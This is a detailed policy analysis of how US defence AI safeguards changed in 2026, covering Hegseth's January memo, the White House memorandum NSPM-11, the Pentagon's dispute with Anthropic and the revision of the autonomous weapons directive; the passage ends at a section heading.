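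Testers are likewise to produce enough evidence for a quick decision on fielding, "not an exhaustive checklist that delays deployment". The Air Force will meet its legal obligations but challenge any older, non-statutory requirement that adds no direct value for the warfighter. The legal obligations it cites include privacy, information security, records and accessibility for disabled users. The Responsible AI guidance is non-statutory, so it is open to challenge.

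There is a decent case for this approach, because checklists accumulate items that nobody needs and it is sensible to match the amount of testing to the risk of the mission. The Department of the Air Force also wants testing to continue throughout a system's life. Applied well, the policy would drop some paperwork but keep the test in snow, because a commander wants to know whether the software works there. Much depends on who decides that a test adds no value. The strategy makes "mission owners", the officials in charge of each functional area, primarily responsible for delivering capability quickly, and they will often be the ones who object to a test. A promised implementation plan may set limits on such decisions and could bring back some of the Responsible AI material.

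The strategy also does little about the Air Force's complaint to GAO. It calls for security requirements and risk checks for vendors, and for vendors to allow freedom of use, but not for them to reveal more about how they made their models.

The Navy's position is less clear. Its new Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence also covers the Marine Corps. The announcement, the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), promotes speed and an "AI-first" fleet. It doesn't mention Responsible AI, though the strategy itself may.

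It says the Department of the Navy wants to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". The people closest to a system often know its faults best. An officer on a ship, for example, may know better than an official in Washington when a target recogniser fails. But junior officials also have less time, less training in AI and less freedom to displease a commander. If many more of them are to decide which risks are acceptable, they will need simple tools for assessing those risks, including on the classified networks where the Marine Corps said it had none.

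## Comparing the new policy with the old, clause by clause

The Air Force strategy draws on a memo Hegseth signed in January 2026, and that memo cites an order President Trump signed a year earlier. The policy change therefore starts at the White House, although the White House's written policy has been less harsh toward Responsible AI than Hegseth's.

### What changed at the White House

Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main AI order, dealt mostly with civilian agencies and the companies building the most powerful models. It mattered to DoD mainly because it called for a separate memorandum on AI in national security. When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway were unaffected because they were older than the order and had never depended on it.

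Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. He also called for AI free of ideological bias, a theme of nearly every later document. He told officials to find and undo actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. That review did not cover the principles or the Pathway either. The order added no safety requirements.

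The national security memorandum, NSM-25 of October 2024, mattered more to the Pentagon. It came with a governance framework that barred some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of the loop on decisions to use nuclear weapons. For other uses, which it called "high-impact", the framework required risk assessments, testing and human oversight. NSM-25 outlasted the order that led to it by more than 16 months. On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

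According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), Trump discarded layered reviews before deployment but kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties. He also added something. Under NSPM-11, all AI that national security agencies adopt must have four qualities:

- *Reliability*: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- *Robustness*: it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions.
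- *Steerability*: people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they set.
- *Controllability*: people can monitor the system and its results, and correct it when necessary.

The robustness requirement is stricter than anything in the 2020 principles, under which a system has to be reliable only within its defined uses. A team applying the requirement to the target recogniser would have to consider how the software performs in snow, even if the team planned to use it only in the desert. Trump also ordered standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk, both due for White House review by 3 October 2026.

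Enforcement is lopsided, however. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year, but a commander who ignores it answers only to the normal chain of command. *Small Wars Journal* points out that nobody has to report whether agencies respect the bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service".

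Two former officials were more positive in separate assessments published in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He notes that Biden's approach sent the most advanced models to NIST for voluntary testing, whereas national security agencies will now do their own testing and write assurance into contracts. Some voluntary testing continues. Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Michael Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" from NSM-25, but questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out its own policy.

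That doubt is reasonable, but Responsible AI staff can still use the text. Trump ordered Hegseth to make all relevant DoD policies consistent with NSPM-11, to review them every year, and specifically to update Directive 3000.09. An official who wants to keep a testing requirement can now cite a document that Trump signed. When Hegseth gave his own definition of Responsible AI in January 2026, the presidential document to cite was still Biden's NSM-25.

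### Four sentences in a six-page memo

The Department of War memo of 9 January 2026 deals with Responsible AI in one paragraph, under a heading that promises "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The paragraph has four sentences:

1. DoD must not use AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.
2. It must use models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.
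3. The CDAO has 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment has 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
4. The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

None of this defines Responsible AI. Hegseth defined it three days later, in a speech at SpaceX's base in Texas. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. Hegseth said this applied "effective immediately". He also rejected "equitable AI" by name, whereas the memo mentions only diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology".

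A speech is not a DoD issuance, so a lawyer could argue that the three-part definition has no formal force, though few officials would want to make that argument to the Secretary. Anyone rewriting the department's guidance still has to work from the memo, which is narrower than the speech and mostly about which models to buy.

Both texts seem written for chatbots. The memo's test of truthfulness applies to "responses to user prompts", which makes sense for a model that summarises intelligence reports, but it is less clear what truthfulness would mean for a drone. The 2020 principles mostly describe what people must do, such as take care, keep records, test the system and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways, while Hegseth's standard mostly describes what the model should be like when DoD buys it.

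### What "any lawful use" changes

AI companies usually publish usage policies that customers must accept. Suppose a supplier's policy forbids using its model to choose targets, but DoD's lawyers conclude that one such use would be legal. Under the old contracts, the supplier could object, whereas an "any lawful use" clause lets DoD go ahead. The clause removes a check that didn't depend on DoD's own judgement, though it doesn't make any illegal use legal. The loss of that check later became the central issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

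A use of AI can be lawful and still be a bad idea. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but it sets no maximum error rate for target-recognition software used in snow. Such limits have to come from DoD's own guidance, its testers or its suppliers. Hegseth's memo uses contract terms to weaken suppliers' limits and lists test and evaluation among the obstacles to remove.

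Contract language also can't stop a model from refusing a request, because developers train some refusals into the model itself. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the department asked OpenAI for such a system. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects tension between the clause and the safety guardrails in commercial products, and suggests that some companies may need a separate product strategy for the military.

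### Blockers, waivers and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth's list of "blockers" covers data sharing, authorities to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and any other policy that slows experiments or fielding. In the speech he also warned staff, "You want to block? You can work somewhere else."

This weakens the best defence of the RAI Toolkit, because an official who uses its records to refuse an authority to operate may now look like a blocker. Hegseth also wants offices to accept each other's authorisations quickly, so a system that a lenient office authorises could spread to stricter ones.

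The Barrier Removal Board puts this attitude into practice. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who also oversees the CDAO, must set it up. The board meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and can escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The memo doesn't set criteria for granting waivers, require waivers to be published, or reserve a seat for the Responsible AI Division.

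The limit on how often the target recogniser may mark civilian trucks isn't statutory, so the board could waive it for a commander short of time. Nothing in the AI Ethical Principles, the Pathway or the toolkit is statutory either. However, the board can't waive requirements enacted by Congress, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the fiscal 2026 defence act requires DoD to develop standards and frameworks for governing its AI as well as to speed up adoption.

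Waivers can be useful because they exempt one program while leaving the rule in place for all the others. It is also better for a known group of officials to approve an exception than for a hurried team to ignore the rule. But waivers only work if someone keeps count of them. If the board waived the same testing rule for 30 programs, the rule would no longer matter in practice, and people outside the department might not know. No public list of the board's waivers is known.

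The line in the memo most likely to alarm people who work on AI safety is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its designers and users intend. Hegseth may have meant this or he may have meant agreement among offices, and the memo doesn't make clear which. There is some support for the second reading in the speech, where a similar line comes just after a complaint about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

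If he did mean AI alignment, the problem is that he ranked the two risks the same way for every use of AI. For a tool that drafts meeting notes he is probably right, since mistakes do little harm and delay wastes people's time. But the same memo launches Agent Network, a project on AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A general rule about speed can't determine how much misbehaviour is tolerable there, because that depends on what the agents can do without a human.

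Two less quotable passages may affect practice more. The first requires the CDAO to measure how fast projects deploy, how long their development cycles take, how much people use them and what difference they make to missions. Future funding depends mainly on the usage and mission figures. The required measures don't include errors, accidents or failed tests. Measuring "mission impact" might expose a tool that fails badly and often, but a tool that makes unnoticed errors about a few trucks could score very well.

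The other passage requires DoD to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This is sensible because the field moves fast and old models have their own safety problems. But a new version can behave differently from the last one, so earlier test results may no longer apply. If a supplier releases a version every two months, a careful team has to repeat its tests six times a year. This calls for more testers and better automated tests, but the memo lists neither among the enablers the CDAO is meant to build.

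### The five principles against the new definition

Hegseth kept none of the five principles whole:

| Principle of 2020 | Closest wording in January 2026 | Judgement | Closest wording in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Use "within the laws"; one accountable leader for each priority project | Narrowed | Commanders and agency heads stay accountable |
| Equitable | "Gone are the days of equitable AI" | Dropped | A ban on ideological bias only |
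| Traceable | Nothing | Unmentioned | Nothing |
| Reliable | "Factually accurate" and "employed securely" | Narrowed | Reliability, robustness and testing |
| Governable | Nothing | Unmentioned | Controllability |

It is hard to judge whether the *Responsible* principle survives. Hegseth wants named people held accountable, but mainly for results and pace. In the speech, he summed up the question for project leaders as "what have you accomplished this week?" Esper's principle made people accountable for using AI with care. NSPM-11 comes closer to that principle by holding commanders accountable for civil liberties and lawful use.

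*Equitable* is the only principle that Hegseth rejected by name, and he may have rejected something other than what DoD had adopted. The 2020 text is about minimising unintended bias, which for the target recogniser concerns accuracy and has little to do with DEI. One could even defend a bias check under the new definition, because software that is wrong more often in one region isn't "factually accurate" there. The Air Force seems to have reasoned similarly when it kept a line on the operational risks of unintended bias. But an engineer who wants to propose a fairness test now has to call it something else, and some engineers won't propose one at all.

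*Reliable* survives in part. The January texts keep accuracy and security but omit safety and testing throughout a system's life, which the old principle also covered. Because they list testing among the blockers, "narrowed" if anything understates the change. The June memorandum largely repairs this, at least on paper.

Hegseth did not comment on *traceable* or *governable*. His memo does tell program managers to make suppliers expose their interfaces and provide enough documentation for other companies to connect to their systems. This helps DoD replace a supplier, but it doesn't provide traceability, because an auditor wouldn't learn from it which footage the supplier used to train its model.

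Legally, the two principles that the new policy doesn't mention should still apply, unless someone has cancelled Esper's memo without announcing it. An earlier memo normally stands where a later one doesn't conflict with it, and being able to switch a system off doesn't conflict with its being truthful, secure or lawful. But Hegseth also said that DoD would judge AI models "on this standard alone". Taken literally, that means a buyer couldn't prefer a model because its developer keeps better records.

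In the memo, Hegseth orders every component to comply with *Creating Data Advantage*, a DoD memo of May 2021, but he doesn't mention the memo Hicks signed that month, which reaffirmed the principles and created the Working Council. So he was willing to keep Biden-era policy when it was useful to him. This is limited evidence, but the omission of Responsible AI was probably a choice, or at least a sign of how little it mattered to whoever drafted the memo.

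GAO has treated the old and new meanings of Responsible AI as compatible. In its October 2026 report, it still describes Responsible AI as the approach that puts the AI Ethical Principles into practice, and then says that Hegseth "clarified" it. That is a fair reading of the documents, but it is harder to apply in a program office, where the two meanings can lead staff to choose different models.

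### The arguments for and against

The administration's best argument is that private companies should not decide how the military operates. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports Michael's view that no single company should control the rules of the US military. Stone reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the terms of Biden-era AI contracts had alarmed Michael, who said their restrictions could have paralysed missions in real time, including the planning and execution of combat operations. The argument has force even if one dislikes Hegseth, because voters can remove a President and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's policy team. A supplier that can withdraw permission in the middle of an operation also endangers the troops relying on its model.

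Hegseth's more familiar argument is about speed. He says the department added "layer upon layer" of committees that coordinated but never made decisions, while its rivals moved faster. The history of Responsible AI partly supports him. The Working Council stopped meeting for months under the official who had created it, and the CDAO's charter came out 29 months late. An observer could reasonably conclude that the old system did more to produce documents than to improve safety.

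But this argument is at least as good a reason to fix the safeguards as to waive them. The failures of 2022 to 2024 mostly came from too few staff, unclear duties and missing policy. The January memo doesn't address any of these for Responsible AI, and a month after Hegseth signed the memo, only three of the division's ten posts were filled. If DoD waives requirements while it is short of people to judge risk, some of the time it saves will come from not checking what could go wrong.

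The argument that elected officials should set the limits on military AI also has a gap, because someone has to write those limits down. Nguyen asks who gets to set them: the AI company, the executive branch with its own reading of "lawful", the courts or Congress. For now, it is mostly the executive branch. The "any lawful use" clause would worry critics much less if DoD had firm, public rules to replace the suppliers' rules. Instead, Hegseth removed the suppliers' limits and told staff to remove internal ones at the same time.

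Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) also warns that commanders may interpret DoD's existing policy on human control of autonomous weapons differently or ignore it, because Hegseth neither rescinded nor reaffirmed it. The article describes this as the sort of discrepancy that the missing ethics principles are meant to address. Its headline is a little unfair, since the memo omits ethics but doesn't abolish the principles. The article also finds much in common between Hegseth's strategy and the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which pushed for rapid adoption of commercial models too.

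### Whether anyone carried out the orders

The benchmarks for model objectivity were due on 9 April 2026, but no public version is known. The nearest equivalent is a 20 October memo to acquisition leaders, described in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). It came from John Tenaglia, the head of pricing and contracting policy, not from the CDAO. Tenaglia presented it as support for Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" and the White House budget office's follow-up guidance. His templates ask suppliers of large language models for documents showing that their products are truth-seeking and politically neutral. The templates aren't benchmarks, which would let DoD run a test and compare scores.

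This guidance may slightly improve traceability. The Pentagon must now get enough information from a supplier to judge whether its model complies, and the Air Force had complained to GAO that suppliers revealed too little. The documents might also help a team that wants to check how a model performs in snow, as well as whether it is politically biased. Under Trump's order, models should also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, which would be useful in any system that briefs a commander. How much suppliers disclose will depend on the contracting staff, because components can adapt the templates to each purchase.

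The "any lawful use" language was due on 8 July 2026. In February, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) described it as "not yet publicly released". No standard DoD clause has become public since, though one may exist in unpublished guidance. The policy has still advanced through individual deals. Toh and Mullins report that agreements with other AI companies appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models.

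The idea has spread beyond DoD. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a clause giving the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful government purpose". Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the agency issued a policy for immediate use around the start of October, after taking in some public comments. NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A future Secretary who wanted to restore suppliers' limits would have to deal with that presidential memorandum as well as Hegseth's memo.

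The missing documents don't show that officials resisted, because DoD has also missed dates for things Hegseth plainly wanted. In January he announced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil "later this month". The department didn't announce Grok's arrival until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The order to align existing guidance had no deadline, and there is little sign that the CDAO has finished the work. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes told Federal News Network that the CDAO had refocused on executing Hegseth's strategy. Yet GAO reported in October that the CDAO's Policy Branch still "plans to" develop new AI policy or adjust existing policy. No Responsible AI document is publicly known to have changed because of the January memo. The RAI Toolkit lost much of its language on society and rights,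 but at least some of those edits date from September 2025 or earlier, four months before Hegseth signed anything on the subject.

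## Safeguards that depend on department policy: the Anthropic dispute and the autonomous weapons directive

The biggest public fight over military AI safeguards in 2026 concerned two prohibitions that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had in its terms for DoD. When Anthropic refused to drop them, Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. If suppliers can't hold DoD to limits they set, more depends on DoD's own policies, and the main one for weapons is Directive 3000.09.

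### Two limits on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). DoD gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for DoD were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

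These limits existed only in writing, since Anthropic could not see DoD's prompts or block a particular use. If an officer had let Claude choose and attack targets by itself, the company might never have found out.

In autumn 2025, DoD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and DoD asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A better model could resolve the objection about reliability, but the surveillance objection would remain because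 it is partly about the law.

The Pentagon argued that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add more. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

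Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, puts the case for Hegseth well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

### The designation and the two court rulings

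On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as DoD six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes, and DoD's Chief Information Officer gave components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Because Congress assigned challenges under one of the statutes to a particular appeals court, Anthropic had to sue twice, and got opposite results.

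| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for DoD, by two votes to one |
| View of DoD's motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |

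In California, Judge Rita Lin found that a four-page memo by Michael contained the government's whole rationale. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this, and the government's lawyers later argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Lin also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that said, "I think we are very close here." If Michael had considered Anthropic a saboteur, he probably would not have wanted a deal with it.

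According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the court's interference in an "active military conflict". Its final ruling also went against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that DoD can't keep using old versions forever.

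An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told DoD before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

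Katsas has a point that a supplier with strong views about how its model is used can build those views into its next model. But any company that trains its own models can do this, so his reading could cover many suppliers. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

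On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The designation under the 2018 law remains in place.

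Even a complete court victory for Anthropic wouldn't restore its two limits at the Pentagon, because courts can protect a company from punishment for refusing a sale but can't make DoD buy on its terms. Lin noted that DoD is free to choose its AI suppliers, and her ruling lets it lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### No visible role for Responsible AI

A Responsible AI office could have helped to check Amodei's claim about autonomous warfare, which is the kind of check the "reliable" principle is for. The CDAO could have defined a few missions, measured how often Claude made serious errors and given both sides the results. DoD and its cloud providers already evaluated each new Claude model before approving it, so a request for this test would not have been unusual.

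There is no public evidence that anyone made it. In Lin's account, the decisions came from Hegseth, Michael, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Chief Information Officer, who supplied the risk analysis. Lin mentions the CDAO only as the office that awarded the 2025 agreement. The words "Responsible AI" appear only in the heading of the section of Hegseth's January memo where he demanded "any lawful use" terms. The account does not mention the AI Ethical Principles, the Pathway or the toolkit.

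Responsible AI staff may have given advice in private, which a court ruling on procurement law might not mention. But a division of three people was unlikely to have much influence in a dispute that the Secretary was handling himself.

### When the contract points back to policy

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It has published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, and two of them concern weapons:

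- On human control, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- On testing, AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through rigorous verification under Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites with a date, 25 January 2023.

Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare regardless of DoD policy, but OpenAI's human control clause forbids it only where another rule already requires human control, and DoD writes many of those rules.

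Suppose a contract for the target recogniser contains the same wording, and DoD policy requires an operator to approve each truck before a weapon fires at it. The Deputy Secretary then signs a new policy that lets a commander approve strikes across a whole valley for an hour, with the software picking the trucks. The contract now allows something it ruled out the day before, although its wording hasn't changed. The supplier has had no chance to object, and may not even know about the change if the policy is in a memo that only people with access cards can read.

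The clause may also exclude less than it seems to under existing policy. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this doesn't mean constant control by an operator. DoD could therefore argue that once it has approved an autonomous weapon under the directive, its policy no longer "requires human control" of that weapon, so the clause doesn't apply. OpenAI might well disagree, but the argument is reasonable given the published wording.

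The testing clause looks more durable because it names a dated version of the directive. If DoD issues a weaker directive, OpenAI can argue that the 2023 testing rules still bind the department for as long as the contract lasts. DoD could reply that the date only identifies the version in force when the parties signed. Even on OpenAI's reading, the date protects only the testing rules, not the separate, undated promise about human control.

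OpenAI has one advantage that Anthropic lacked. It says its deployment lets it run and update classifiers, programs that check whether anyone is crossing its red lines, so it might notice a forbidden use. But if OpenAI and DoD disagree about whether a use breaches the contract, the answer will depend partly on DoD's policy at the time.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does not address Anthropic's other concern, surveillance. OpenAI published additional contract language on domestic surveillance in early March, but SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a report that the parties had not yet formally signed it.

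It makes sense for a contract to follow current policy, because DoD would struggle to run hundreds of AI systems under different versions of the same rule. Policy can also become stricter. A contract signed in 2022 and tied to current policy would have automatically picked up the directive's 2023 requirement for plans on following the AI Ethical Principles. This arrangement suits a supplier that trusts the Pentagon's current and future leaders. A supplier worried about a particular use would be better protected by a contract that explicitly restricts it, if DoD will still sign one after its dispute with Anthropic.

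### Directive 3000.09 from 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense under President Obama, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was written to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", in which DoD weapons attack something nobody meant to attack.

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can pick its own targets and attack them once someone has switched it on. It doesn't ban such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office at the time of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Instead it sets conditions of three main kinds:

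- *Human judgment.* Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DoD has never fixed what level is appropriate. The US told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting.
- *Testing.* Weapons have to work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow people to end an engagement and hold up against enemy manipulation.
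- *Senior review.* Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the military fields them. Some types are exempt.

The flexible standard on human judgment is defensible because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a commander planning a strike on a parked convoy may have hours. But that flexibility also makes it hard to show that anyone has violated the standard. Senior review is more concrete, since an official either approved a weapon or didn't. However, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that DoD has said little about which weapons have gone through review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a review has ever stopped one.

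The first Trump administration left the directive largely unchanged. The next major update came on 25 January 2023, when Kathleen Hicks signed a version that created a working group to support the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". The Department of Defense attributed the update partly to new technology and partly to its rule that officials must periodically reissue directives.

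The basic approach has therefore lasted since 2012, longer than anything in the Responsible AI program. The military has its own reasons to want it, because a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill American troops. This self-interest gives the testing rules some protection, but it protects civilians less well, since a weapon can endanger them without endangering the side that fires it.

### The revision due in September 2026

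In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and no reissued version was publicly known by early December. The 2023 text is probably still in force, so it is too early to say what the revision changes. A separate law requires DoD to tell Congress about changes to this directive, so members may learn of a revision before the public does.

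The definitions in the forthcoming version will deserve as much attention as its sentence on human judgment. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Such weapons generally don't need the senior review. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of a target group. Just Security raises the case of a drone swarm that arrives 20 minutes later, after the tanks have scattered. It isn't clear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

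If officials widened the definition to cover "any armoured vehicle in this area", many more weapons could avoid senior review without any change to the promise of appropriate human judgment. But there is also a case for changing the definitions, because the current ones focus on the individual weapon. An AI agent that finds targets, plans a strike and assigns it to several drones doesn't fit them neatly. A good revision could bring such systems clearly under the rules, and its drafters could cite Trump's requirements for robustness and controllability.

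Yearly reviews also have advantages and drawbacks. They could help the directive keep up with AI, which changes quickly, after more than ten years without a major update. But a weapon can take longer than a year to develop, and testers need to know which rules it will have to meet. Suppliers whose contracts refer to "Department policy" would also have to check every year whether their limits had changed.

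Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected mainly to the haste. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked six questions, with answers due in two weeks. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether DoD had assessed the risk that an enemy would manipulate a US weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. This was a shrewd way to argue for testing to an administration that cares more about military strength than ethics.

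Finally, Gallego asked who would handle the risk of civilian harm from autonomous weapons, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new DoD organisation, had any staff for it. After the cuts at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, DoD had few people left whom it could name in reply. A letter from one senator has no legal force, so Hegseth could revise the directive without answering the letter.

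### Congress's attempt to put the rules into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried something stronger. On 10 June 2026 it approved a draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 that would write much of the directive into law, as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports. The language mostly came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The draft would:

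- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keep commanders and operators ultimately responsible for the use of force;
- require ways for operators to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- put the existing senior review into statute and add criteria for testing;
- set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
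- prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Several of these go well beyond the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the target recogniser led to a strike on a civilian truck, investigators could look up why the software had marked it. Teams working on similar software could learn about the mistake from the repository, the kind of sharing the Pathway's yearly reports were supposed to provide. Failing to keep the repository would break the law, unlike failing to write those reports.

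A statute would also strengthen contracts like OpenAI's. The human control clause refers to "law" as well as "Department policy", so it would cover any requirement for human control that Congress enacted, and Hegseth couldn't remove that requirement by revising a directive. The benefit would depend on the wording, since "human judgment" in a statute is open to the same argument as in the directive. The provisions on supervision and intervention would be less open to it.

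The draft has weaknesses. One of its requirements is that weapons comply with DoD policy, so that requirement would change whenever the policy did. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills, so it does less to secure the second of Anthropic's limits. It doesn't ban using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have done. And it assigns the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, after staff cuts in 2025.

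The draft urges DoD to "maximize uses" of military AI and largely supports the department's plans for generative AI and agents. This probably helped the draft win Republican votes, and it suggests that some safeguards can attract support from people who want the military to adopt AI quickly.

The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave far more to the department's discretion. For example, Hegseth would have to consider human intervention but could decide for himself what to require.

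In the summer, Liang considered it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate provisions. There is no firm evidence that either version had become law by early December 2026. Until someone can cite an enacted section, the Senate's rules are best treated as a proposal and the 2023 directive as the safeguard in force.

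## Deciding how far safety advocates should rely on these offices

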